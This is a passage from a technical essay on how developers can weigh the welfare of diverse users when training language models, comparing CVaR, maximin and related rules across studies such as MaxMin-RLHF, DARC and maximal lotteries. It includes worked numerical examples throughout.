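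How much a unanimous preference should count depends partly on why people share it. Suppose Maya gains 20 from a policy in state 1 and loses 20 in state 2, while Noor loses 20 in state 1 and gains 20 in state 2. If Maya thinks state 1 has a probability of 60% and Noor thinks it has a probability of 40%, each expects to gain 4. Both favour the policy, but only because they disagree about the odds. *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) repeats the example of two people who both want to fight a duel because each is sure of winning. Mongin proved that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, a society that maximises expected utility can't respect all their unanimous preferences.

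When the uncertainty is about people's tastes, there may be no unanimous preference to respect. Maya knows whether she likes what Risky would give her, even if the developer doesn't. In state 1 she would vote for Risky and Noor for Safe, and in state 2 they would do the opposite. Risky is better for each of them only according to the developer's estimates. One of them is sure to get nothing from it and would object if asked. This makes the ex post choice easier to defend than when Maya and Noor share the developer's uncertainty, for example about which of them a software update will help.

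### Rules between ex ante and ex post

Ben-Porath and colleagues propose a family of rules that can take account of both people's prospects and the final distribution. A "min-of-means" rule starts with a set of weightings, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among the cells of the table. The policy's score is its lowest weighted average. This is the method of Ms. Ambiguous, applied to every combination of a person and a state. Mongin and Pivato illustrate it with four weightings:

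| Maya, state 1 | Noor, state 1 | Maya, state 2 | Noor, state 2 | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | | | **Lowest** | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The order is now Q, P, R. Every weighting gives each state a total weight of 0.5, so the rule can shift weight between Maya and Noor but can't change the odds of the states. Q therefore scores the same as a policy that gives both of them 0.5 for certain. CVaR over the pooled cells is also a min-of-means rule, but its weightings can put extra weight on any cell, regardless of the person or the state, so it can't distinguish between the three policies.

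A simpler member of the family is the average of the ex ante and ex post scores. With the minimum as the welfare function, P scores 0.25, Q scores 0.5 and R scores 0. Ben-Porath and colleagues mention a similar average that uses the Gini index. Mongin and Pivato object mainly to the size of the family. It isn't clear how to choose the weightings or what they mean.

Gajdos and Maurin prove that, under five axioms, a policy's score must lie strictly between its ex ante and ex post scores whenever those differ. Under the most important axiom, one policy is better than another if it is at least as good for each person's prospects and in every state, and better for at least one person's prospects or in at least one state. A developer who cares only about final distributions would reject this axiom, because improving someone's prospects wouldn't matter to her if every final distribution were equally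 good. The theorem is unlikely to persuade her, but it shows that caring even slightly about both prospects and final distributions leads to a compromise. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, reach another compromise by adding to a generalised Gini rule a term for how closely people's fortunes move together.

A weighted average can have the problems of both methods. With 60% of the weight on the ex ante score and 40% on the ex post score, Risky scores 3 and Safe scores 4, so the rule picks Safe even though both people have better prospects under Risky. The same weights give Swap 1.2 and Steady 1, so the rule also picks Swap, which has the worse distribution in every state.

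Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, recommends a rule that avoids the second problem and limits the first. The rule takes the average, across states, of the equally distributed equivalent, which is the payoff that would be just as good as the state's actual payoffs if everyone received it. With square roots, Risky is as good as giving each person 2.5 in either state, so it scores 2.5. Safe scores 4.

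Fleurbaey's rule gives a different answer when people share the risk. Suppose a policy called Shared gives Maya and Noor 10 each in state 1 and 0 each in state 2. Fleurbaey's rule scores Shared at 5 and ranks it above Safe, as Maya and Noor both would. Averaging the square roots over people and states ranks Safe higher, with a score of 2 against 1.58 for Shared, because it applies the concave function to risk as well as to inequality. Fleurbaey's rule applies the function only to differences between people. However, it doesn't meet Diamond's objection, because it scores both P and R at 0.25.

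Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, extend this approach to people with different attitudes to risk. They replace the distribution in each state with an equal one that society considers just as good. They then find the certain outcome each person would accept in exchange for this equalized prospect, and rank policies by the resulting levels of well-being. The method follows from requiring society to prefer a policy with a better result in every state, and to respect unanimous preferences between prospects with no inequality in any state.

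If society must also maximise expected utility, its utility function for these equal prospects is a weighted sum of individual utilities, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Fleurbaey and Zuber then strengthen the unanimity condition and require that society's ranking of riskless outcomes not depend on people's attitudes to risk. Under mild further assumptions, only maximin meets these conditions. This argument for maximin doesn't assume that anyone fears becoming the worst-off person. Those who find maximin too extreme can accept the weaker unanimity condition, let attitudes to risk affect how much inequality matters, or give up expected utility for society.

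The method can change practical advice. The economist Christian Gollier had earlier concluded that unemployment benefits should rise when wages fall. Fleurbaey and Zuber find that concern about inequality can weaken or reverse this advice, because benefits that rise with wages reduce inequality in good times. If the worst-off have very strong priority, benefits should stay fixed so that unemployed people are fully insured.

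### One setting for hypotheses and another for people

A developer can choose one rule for hypotheses and another for people, but she also has to decide which to apply first. The following table shows which of Risky, Safe and Shared is best for each combination of the mean and the minimum.

| Rule for hypotheses | Rule for people | Best if she combines people first | Best if she combines hypotheses first |
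|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | Risky and Shared (5) | Risky and Shared (5) |
| Mean | Minimum | Shared (5) | Risky and Shared (5) |
| Minimum | Mean | Risky (5) | Safe (4) |
| Minimum | Minimum | Safe (4) | Safe (4) |

In the third row, the developer is cautious about hypotheses but not about people. If she combines people first, she chooses Risky, because the average is 5 under either hypothesis and so she sees no risk in it, even though one person always gets nothing. If she combines hypotheses first, she is cautious on behalf of each person separately and chooses Safe. A developer who is cautious about uncertainty in the hope of protecting the worst-off user could therefore choose the policy that is worse for that user if she combines people first.

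Pooled CVaR has only one setting, the tail share. Below about 83%, it ranks Safe first. Above that, it ranks Risky and Shared equally, so no tail share makes it rank Shared above Risky.

Hayashi and Lombardi give general formulas for both orders, with one set of weights for caution about uncertainty and another for aversion to inequality. CVaR fits these formulas, so a developer could use one tail share for hypotheses and another for people. The tail share for hypotheses should depend on how reliable her probabilities are, while the tail share for people expresses a judgement about priority. Hayashi and Lombardi report that if the two orders must always agree, only utilitarian rules are left. (Using the minimum for both is an exception, but it ignores every gain outside the worst cell.)

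Lobo, Payan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-matchings under Uncertainty*, assign reviewers to conference papers, choosing a welfare function separately from a way to handle uncertainty. Nobody knows how well a reviewer suits a paper until the review arrives, so they estimate the match with machine learning. They measure welfare as either the total or the average for the worst-off group, such as papers in one subject area. To handle uncertainty, they maximise either the CVaR of that welfare or its worst case over a set of plausible values. They combine people first, calculating welfare for each possible set of values before applying CVaR or the worst case. Given a sample of possible values, linear programming can find the assignment with the highest CVaR for either welfare function.

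Lobo and colleagues protect groups because protecting each individual stops being useful in a large, uncertain problem. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and each has an independent 1% chance of getting a worthless answer. The chance that nobody gets one is about 1 in 23,000. The expected minimum across users is almost zero, and it would also be almost zero if the risk were 5%, so it is nearly the same for a good policy and a much worse one. Group averages avoid this problem, but a group's average can be high even when one of its members does badly.

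### Making up for it later

Many systems serve the same people repeatedly, which makes time a third dimension. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, study how to share out resources automatically when decisions repeat and outcomes are uncertain. In their simplest example, two people have to do a task twice. Doing it alone costs one person 10 and the other nothing, while splitting it costs each of them 8. The designer wants to keep the higher of the two costs low, which could mean any of the following:

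| What the designer adds up or compares | Split both times | Take turns | Toss a coin each time | Toss once for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expected cost, added over the two rounds | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Higher actual cost in each round, averaged and added | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Higher expected total | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Higher actual total, averaged | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

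Splitting the task is best only in the second row, where the designer wants equal costs in every round and doesn't let one round make up for another. In the last row, two separate coin tosses are worse than one, because the same person may lose both. Taking turns gives each person a total cost of 10 for certain, although it looks unfair in each round.

Hall and colleagues also simulate a week of bus services in a city and its suburb. The operator can assign spare buses to either area, and demand in the city changes from day to day. All four approaches give the same result for a utilitarian operator, but their results differ for an operator who wants to protect whichever area gains less. Insisting on equality every day leaves both areas with less benefit over the week than other approaches. Planning for equal expected benefits works well in a typical week but leaves a large gap between the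 areas if city demand is high every day. Tracking what has happened and compensating the area that has fallen behind produces a much smaller gap in both kinds of week.

This last approach requires memory, but Hall and colleagues show that a running total for each person is enough. A chatbot that gave Noor a poor answer on Monday could then give her needs more weight on Tuesday. However, while a bus operator can measure waiting times, a chatbot's developer has to infer how well each answer served Noor, often from the same noisy preference data that left it unclear what she wants. Giving her needs more weight later also can't undo an irreversible mistake.

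All four approaches average over what might happen. Hall and colleagues suggest that some designers may prefer CVaR, but leave open how its extra caution would interact with the last approach's existing sensitivity to risk.

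## Tail objectives for language models with diverse users: methods and results

Developers rarely have a direct measure of how well a language model serves each user, so they compute tails from whatever scores they have. The worst 10% of those scores may not correspond to any group of people.

Suppose a chatbot follows policy A on every prompt. Each answer is worth 0 to the same one of its ten users and 10 to the other nine. Suppose also that several accurate reward models all predict the average value of an answer, which is 9. At a tail share of 10%, the chatbot's CVaR depends on what the developer puts in the tail:

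| Tail over | The worst 10% are | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| People | The users it serves worst | 0 |
| Reward models | The models that score it lowest | 9 |
| Sampled responses | Its lowest-scoring answers to a prompt | 9 |
| Prompts | The questions it handles worst | 9 |

Only the first row describes a distribution among people. The other three tails can reveal problems, such as an occasional dangerous answer, but a developer could fix all of those problems and still fail the same user every time.

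### Raising the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to groups of users. If group u makes up a share η(u) of the population and prefers one answer to another with probability pᵤ, then a single reward model with enough data learns the weighted average:

p = sum over groups u of η(u) × pᵤ

For example, if 90% of users belong to a group that picks X over Y 80% of the time, and the other 10% belong to a group that picks X only 20% of the time, users pick X 74% of the time overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the pooled reward is 1.05 higher for X than for Y, but the minority's reward is 1.39 lower for X than for Y.

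Chakraborty and colleagues call their main theorem an impossibility result. They take the policy that is best under the pooled reward and compare it with the policy that is best for group u alone, using group u's own reward function to judge both. The shortfall is at least

C × ε × (1 − η(u))

where C depends on the model and the training settings, and ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is just the distance between their preference probabilities. The bound is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences. (The outline of the proof seems to support only a bound proportional to the square of ε × (1 − η(u)), which is smaller but follows the same pattern.)

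This is a good reason to doubt that one pooled reward model will serve a small group well, but it doesn't show that maximin is the right remedy. When two groups want opposite answers, any single policy, including the one maximin selects, falls short of the ideal for at least one of them.

The method has two stages. In the first, the developer chooses how many groups to use and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The data must record who made each choice for this stage to work. In the second stage, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward, updates the language model to raise that group's reward, and repeats. The usual penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its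 starting point.

In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated users, 80% of whom liked positive reviews and 20% of whom liked short ones. Training on the pooled reward made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin made them positive and short. These preferences were easy to reconcile because a review can be both positive and short.

The larger test used a model called Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, this fell to 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The next table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups with different preferences:

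| Training | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, ten A to one B | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The B groups did 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin than when they were a small minority in the pooled data. However, MaxMin appears to have learned from equal numbers of A and B users, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the B groups gained 2 to 8 points and the A groups gained 1 to 2. There were only 50 test prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

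Neither group lost anything, which is encouraging but also suggests that priority for the worst-off may not be the main cause of the gains. A reward model that averages two conflicting groups can be poor for both. Replacing it with a good model for each group might help both under almost any rule for combining them, including the mean. The comparisons with pooled reward models don't separate the benefit of having two reward models from the benefit of maximin. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the results don't show whether any real person was better off.

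### Choosing whose feedback to collect

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a welfare function at an earlier stage, when the developer decides whose preferences to ask about. In the paper's setup, the developer can afford human labels for a fifth of the comparisons in a dataset. A language model predicts the remaining labels from a short profile of each user, or persona, and its predictions are more accurate for some personas than others.

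A persona's utility, Uᵢ, is one minus the average squared error of its labels. Human labels count as having no error. The developer then maximises

W = sum over i of wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The exponent ρ works like p in the power means, so ρ = 1 gives a weighted average and lower values give more priority to the worst-off. The weights wᵢ let the developer favour a chosen target group, whether or not its members are badly off. The algorithm repeatedly picks the comparison where a human label should add most to W, using other language models to estimate how wrong each predicted label is. The gain from one label is roughly proportional to

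expected error removed × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Ding and colleagues compared ρ = 1 with ρ = −5. Before any human labels arrived, the average utility was about 0.82, and the worst-off tenth of personas averaged about 0.77. At those levels, ρ = −5 gives a label for a badly represented persona only about a quarter more weight than one for an average persona. Doubling the weight of a target group has a much larger effect.

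In four collections of synthetic personas, moving from ρ = 1 to ρ = −5 raised the utility of the worst-off tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. The paper's method for finding the mistaken labels raised it by 3.2 to 4.6 points over the strongest alternative method. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, with ρ = 1, raised that group's utility by 9 to 10 points, but it used more than a third of the human labels and lowered both the overall average and the utility of the worst-off tenth.

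Unlike the MaxMin experiments, these isolate the effect of the welfare function, and the tail is over simulated people. But the utilities describe the accuracy of the training labels, and most of the welfare function's effect disappeared after training. In two of the collections, the average, tail and target-group results for the personas used in training differed by at most 0.13 points across four settings of the welfare function, while the advantage over choosing labels at random was at least 0.37 points. In these experiments, finding out where the model misunderstood people mattered more than deciding how much priority to give them.

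Thirteen people also ranked answers for 96 pairs of a persona and a prompt. With 1 as the best rank, the average was 2.30 for this method, 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for a model trained on every true label. The raters judged what would suit the person described in a profile, which is easier to arrange than asking the users themselves but less informative.

### Treating raters as a source of risk

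In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and choose among several answers it has written. They treat a rater's satisfaction with an answer as a random variable that covers both differences between people and noise in the ratings. Their basic rule picks the answer with the highest entropic value across ratings. The most successful variant picks the answer with the least spread among those close to the highest value.

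In one of their examples, a user asks whether the existence of the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against Americans. One answer argues that the agency is unconstitutional, and five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4 out of 10. Another calmly explains the legal position and received 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. At β = 1, the entropic values are 2.54 and 6.91, so DARC picks the calmer answer. The first score on each list suggests that one person preferred the bolder answer, 9 to 7. But the calmer answer also has the higher mean, 7.2 against 5.0, so nobody needs to be averse to risk to choose it. (The paper gives its mean as 7.6, which doesn't match the five scores.)

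The main human evaluation used MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions for chatbots:

| Rule for choosing answers | Mean rating | CVaR, worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated mean | 7.56 | 6.73 |
| Highest entropic value | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| Near-highest entropic value, least spread | 8.08 | 7.62 |

The best variant improved the mean rating by 1.04 on the 20% of prompts where raters disagreed most, and by 0.13 where they disagreed least.

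Estimation error probably explains why a rule that sacrifices some of the mean to protect the tail can beat a rule designed to maximise the mean. If the developer has only a few ratings or an imperfect reward model, the answer with the highest estimated mean often ranks first by chance, and chance plays a larger part when scores vary widely. Zou and colleagues similarly point out that an answer which divides raters needs more ratings before anyone can be confident of its mean. DARC therefore seems to be good at picking better answers, but these gains are weak evidence about how much an average user should give up for a dissatisfied one.

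Another of their comparisons does show a trade-off. Applying DARC to a model already trained with a method designed for noisy preference labels lowered the mean rating from 8.17 to 8.15 and raised the CVaR from 7.20 to 7.60. The gain in CVaR is well worth the small loss in mean rating if this tail is one that matters.

The tail in these results consists of prompts, each scored by averaging over raters, so the improvement from 6.73 to 7.62 doesn't show that the least satisfied raters became happier. Five raters per answer are also too few to protect small groups reliably. If a group makes up 10% of the population, there is a 59% chance that five randomly chosen people will include none of its members.

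Most developers won't have even five ratings for each candidate answer, so Zou and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't need them. A language model rewords each answer several times without changing its meaning, and a reward model scores every version. The method uses the spread of these scores to estimate human disagreement. The rank correlation between the spread and actual disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for the length and average score of the answers. The measure identified 64 of the 100 prompts that most divided people.

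The cheaper version measures how sensitive a reward model is to style, as some of its mistakes show. For example, a riddle about overtaking the second runner in a race has one correct answer, and raters agreed about it almost completely, but the reward model's scores changed a lot with the wording. The cheaper version is therefore closer to the ensemble rules for uncertain rewards than to a welfare function, and it does not show who is dissatisfied.

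The drop in the average is also easier to see when reward models supply the scores. With Qwen2.5-14B, the best variant lowered the mean reward from 6.31 to 6.18 and raised the CVaR over prompts from 5.11 to 5.51. Selecting answers by CVaR lowered the mean further, to 5.73, and raised the CVaR over prompts only to 5.16. Selection by CVaR may have done badly because it uses only the lowest few scores, which makes it noisy in small samples.

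### The worst answers to a single prompt

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and a few of those answers may be harmful. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to improve the CVaR of its answers' scores under a single reward model. Earlier methods of this kind fixed the tail share in advance, but this one takes it as an input, so a developer or user can change it without retraining.

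During training, the algorithm draws prompts and tail shares at random and samples several answers to each prompt. A small additional network learns the threshold σ from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each combination of prompt and tail share, and the algorithm uses the shortfalls below that threshold to update the language model. Another small network turns the tail share into weights for mixing five sets of adjustments to part of the language model.

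Most of the experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. Liu and colleagues trained it with tail shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at the values in between. On a task about harmful requests, the worst 20% of its answers had an average safety score of 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that tail share and 5.57 for one trained with a tail share of 90%.

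Training for the worst answers lowered performance across a wider range of answers, slightly on the safety task and more elsewhere. When the task was to write positive film reviews, a model trained for its worst 10% of answers scored 0.79 on its worst 80%, while the adjustable model at the matching setting scored 0.90. On the safety task, the equivalent scores were 9.14 and 9.19. Automatic classifiers produced all these scores. Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge, and its judgments largely agreed with the ranking of the methods, but they acknowledge that human evaluation would be valuable.

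Improving the worst of a chatbot's replies helps every user when it reduces dangerous answers, but it can also penalise variety that users want. Suppose a reward model gives a secular reply to a grieving person 1.0 and a spiritual reply 0.9. If the chatbot gives each half the time, the average reward of the worst 50% of its replies (its CVaR) is 0.9. It can raise this to 1.0 by never giving the spiritual reply, which makes it worse for everyone who wanted one.

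The adjustable setting could also help diverse users by letting each person choose how cautious the model should be on their behalf. Buchak's default of caution applies when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, and users could state theirs through this setting. They would still have to rely on the reward model's scores to determine which answers are bad.

### Strong opponents and difficult prompts

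In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) add risk measures to Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a language model through a game. Two players answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person would prefer that player's answer. Ordinarily, an answer's value is its average chance of winning against the opponent's answers. Horwitz and colleagues replace this average with CVaR or the entropic value.

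Suppose answer X wins 90% of the time against half of the opponent's answers and 30% of the time against the rest. Its average win rate is 60%, but its CVaR at a tail share of 50% is 30%. Answer Y wins 55% of the time against every answer, so its average is lower but its CVaR is higher. A cautious player chooses Y because X usually loses to half of the opponent's answers.

The paper motivates this approach partly with answers that some people love and others hate. A tail over opponents doesn't detect such answers, because each winning probability already pools everyone's preferences. The general formula allows a risk measure over annotators, but in the experiments the tail was over the opponent's answers, except in two variations that grouped training prompts by the severity of the harm.

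The usual game is constant-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so a developer can train one model against itself. Risk measures usually break this symmetry, which could force the developer to train two models. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model is still enough for any risk measure that satisfies the translation condition (adding 1 to every payoff adds 1 to the score). Here the condition is only a computational convenience.

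The test prompts came from a safety dataset. An answer won if a language model judged it better than the alternative and a second model judged it safer. On the hardest eighth of 100 random prompts, the win rate was 27.1% for ordinary training and 37.1% for the best cautious version, with no significant loss in how often the judge preferred its answers overall. The improvement is promising but uncertain, because it was measured on about a dozen prompts and the standard deviations were 12.3 and 9.5 points. On prompts involving the most severe harms, three of the five cautious versions did slightly worse than the best ordinary one.

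Using the same tail share for training and evaluation didn't help either. Training on the worst eighth of the opponent's answers gave a win rate of 30.8% on the hardest eighth of random prompts, compared with 36.8% when training on the worst quarter. This makes sense if the two tails contain different problems. A model can be robust against strong opponents and still struggle with difficult questions. Even if it handles those well, it can serve a particular group badly.

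### Keeping several reward functions

A developer can also avoid choosing a tail by keeping people's conflicting views separate. Halpern and colleagues do this with a set of weighted reward functions that reproduces the share of people who prefer each answer. They prove that finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, even with one prompt. But an approximate set can be small, because the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

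The training method builds the set of reward functions one at a time. The first reward model is trained on the percentage of annotators who chose each answer, whereas many developers would keep only the majority's choice. Each later model is trained on the remaining error, and the algorithm then adjusts all the weights. On four datasets, two to four reward functions matched the percentages better than any single function that always picks one answer could. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

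The developer can then train a separate language model on each reward function. The chatbot can show users answers from all the models (or merge them into one), pick the model that best matches what a user says they want, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, to keep extreme views out of the set. This can remove a minority's views completely. Suppose 90% of people always prefer one answer in each pair and 10% always prefer the other. The majority's reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 10% of the time, and the minority's disagrees 90% of the time, nine times as often. A developer who removes any function that disagrees more than six times as often as the best one will remove the minority's. The average squared error is then 0.1² = 0.01, so the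 remaining set still looks well calibrated. A developer who wants to exclude dangerous views would do better to identify them by their content than by how unusual they are.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats, on average, in majority comparisons. It is also an equilibrium of the game in Nash learning from human feedback if the players maximise their average payoffs and are not penalised for departing from their starting behaviour.

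Suppose three equal groups rank three answers X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, and Z > X > Y. Two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X, so every answer loses to another. The maximal lottery then gives each answer a probability of one third. But if one answer beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, however small its majority.

Maximal lotteries handle near-copies of an answer better than the Borda count, which standard preference learning can resemble. This matters in practice because a language model can produce endless near-copies. Suppose 60 people prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X. Both rules choose X. Now add Y′, a near-copy of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. X gets 120 Borda points from its supporters, while Y gets 60 from them and 80 from its own supporters, so Y wins by 140 to 120. The maximal lottery still chooses X with probability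 1 because X beats both Y and Y′ by 60 to 40.

It does nothing for the other 40 people, however. The next table returns to the choice between X and Y and assumes that an answer is worth 1 to the people who prefer it and 0 to everyone else:

| Method | Chance of X | X supporters | Y supporters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated functions, chosen at random | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
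| Maximin over expected payoffs | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated functions, matched to each user | Varies | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing randomly among calibrated functions gives the minority a share of the answers, but many people on both sides get an answer they don't want. Maximin divides the disappointment equally. Matching each user with a suitable model avoids the disappointment if users can say what they want and the chatbot interprets them correctly.

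Where matching is possible, it helps the minority more than any rule for choosing one shared policy, and in this example it leaves the majority no worse off. Some conflicts will remain, and a developer most needs a welfare function for those. A chatbot that writes a public statement for a divided group has to produce one text, for example, and Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce users' biases.

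### Measuring who gains

A direct test of tail objectives would keep the language model, the users and their reward models the same, and change only how the developer combines the users' scores. It could compare the mean, the minimum and CVaR at a few tail shares, with a personalised system as a further baseline. The users would rate the answers themselves. Ding and colleagues varied only the welfare function, but used simulated people. Zou and colleagues collected ratings from real people, but defined the tail over prompts rather than people.

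Such a test would also need many ratings from each person, because noise can make some users look badly off when nobody is. Suppose 400 people are equally satisfied, with a true average of 7.5 out of 10, and their individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. If each person rates five answers, the lowest 5% of the personal averages will have a mean of about 5.7. A rule could appear to help these people just by making the ratings less noisy.

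The researchers could avoid this by using half of each person's ratings to identify the worst-off users and the other half to measure how satisfied those users are. In the example, their ratings in the second half would average about 7.5, which would show that the apparent tail was only noise. If the same people still scored low, they would be a real group to protect, and the researchers could measure how much each rule helped them and how much it reduced everyone else's satisfaction.

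## Choices made before a tail is computed: scales, groups, weights and tail share

Even a careful test of tail objectives starts from a table that somebody prepared. A developer who promises to maximise the welfare of the worst-off 20% of users has also decided who gets a column in that table, how to score each person, whom to group together and how much weight each column gets. Those decisions can determine which policy wins, and a critic could fairly complain that the formula makes moral choices look technical.

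d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call this work a "preparation stage". Before applying any welfare formula, an observer has to choose comparable scales for everyone's well-being, and other people may not agree with the choice.

### Changing one person's scale

In the earlier example, Ann and Ben's parent has to choose between the city and the suburb. We could divide all of Ann's numbers by four, or subtract 45 from each, without changing which option she prefers or how she would choose between gambles.

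| | City (Ann, Ben) | Suburb (Ann, Ben) | Higher minimum | Higher sum | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60, 39 | 70, 30 | City | Suburb | City |
| Ann's divided by four | 15, 39 | 17.5, 30 | Suburb | City | City |
| Ann's minus 45 | 15, 39 | 25, 30 | Suburb | Suburb | Suburb |

Both changes make maximin switch from the city to the suburb, because Ann now looks like the worse-off child. The subtraction doesn't change which option has the larger sum, because it takes 45 from both. The division does, because Ann's gain from the suburb shrinks from 10 to 2.5 while Ben's loss is still 9. The subtraction reverses the ranking by product, which Nash welfare uses, but the division doesn't change it.

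### What each rule has to compare

Refusing to compare people does not avoid the problem, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Suppose a rule ranks two options using only people's scores for those options, prefers whatever is better for everyone, and never changes its ranking when we stretch or shift one person's scale. If the rule is also continuous, it must be a dictatorship, which follows one person's preferences and ignores everyone else's. Arrow proved a version of this in 1951 for rules that use only each person's ranking of the options. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that adding the relative sizes of each person's own gains does not prevent dictatorship.

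d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which comparisons lead to which rules. They required a rule to treat everyone alike, to welcome any gain that costs nobody anything, and to rank two options without looking at others. If it can compare gains between people but not levels, it has to be the sum. If it can compare levels but not gains, it has to be leximin, provided that it also ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect and isn't the reverse rule that always sides with the best-off.

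To compute CVaR, the developer has to compare people's levels to find out who is in the tail, and their gains to average over the people in it. Suppose two people are in the tail, and users can only grade answers as poor, fair or good. Policy A gives both people a fair answer, and policy B gives one a poor answer and the other a good one. If the grades count as 1, 2 and 4, A averages 2 and B averages 2.5. If they count as 1, 3 and 4, A averages 3 and B still averages 2.5. CVaR therefore favours B under the first coding and A under the second, while maximin favours A under both because it depends only on the order of the grades.

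| Rule | What it compares between people | A change of scale that leaves the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains | Adding a different amount to each person's scores |
| Maximin, leximin | Levels | Any relabelling that keeps the order, if everyone gets the same one |
| CVaR | Levels and gains | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to them |
| Power means between the mean and the minimum | Levels and gains, from a meaningful zero | Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number |
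| Entropic value | Levels and gains, in a meaningful unit | Adding the same amount to everyone's scores |

(Nash welfare is an exception among the power means. It needs a zero for each person but no common unit.)

The moderate rules in this table require a better measure of well-being than the extreme ones. Blackorby and Bossert report that if levels and gains are comparable, but the zero and the unit are otherwise arbitrary, a separable rule that meets some basic conditions of fairness and efficiency must either be leximin or rank outcomes by their sums whenever the sums differ. A prioritarian therefore needs a better measure than a utilitarian does. CVaR avoids this result because it is not separable.

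Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both levels and gains can be compared, the available rules still have to ignore a range of distributional issues. For example, CVaR's ranking never changes when everyone's well-being falls by the same amount under every option.

### What preference data leaves open

Comparisons between answers do not determine the level of a person's scores. A developer can add any constant to one person's scores, even a different constant for each prompt, and fit the data equally well.

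Reward hypotheses have the same problem. If we add 7 to every score in column 1 of the running table, the lowest scores become 7 for policy A, 6 for B and 8 for C. Maximin now ranks B last instead of first, although both tables predict the same comparisons. The mean still ranks A first, then C, then B.

One way to set the zero point is to choose a baseline, as Brown and colleagues did when they measured a robot's regret against a demonstrator. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares each model with a coin toss between two answers. Suppose a user values one answer 1 point more than the other. If the old model gave that answer 90% of the time, the user's welfare was 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4. If a new model gives it 60% of the time, the user's welfare falls to 0.1, which is still above zero, so the new model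 doesn't count as harming the user. With the old model as the baseline, the user would have lost 0.3.

The unit of each person's scale is also unknown. Suppose Maya picks answer X over answer Y 73% of the time and Noor picks it 88% of the time, which imply reward gaps of 1 and 2 under a logistic choice model. Noor may care twice as much as Maya, or she may care equally and read the answers more carefully. In the second case, a developer who adds up the scores would give Noor's preference twice the weight of Maya's only because Noor reads more carefully.

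*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models the gap as the true difference in reward multiplied by a number that depends on the rater. The choices reveal only the product, so the researchers have to fix part of the multiplier in advance to separate the two factors.

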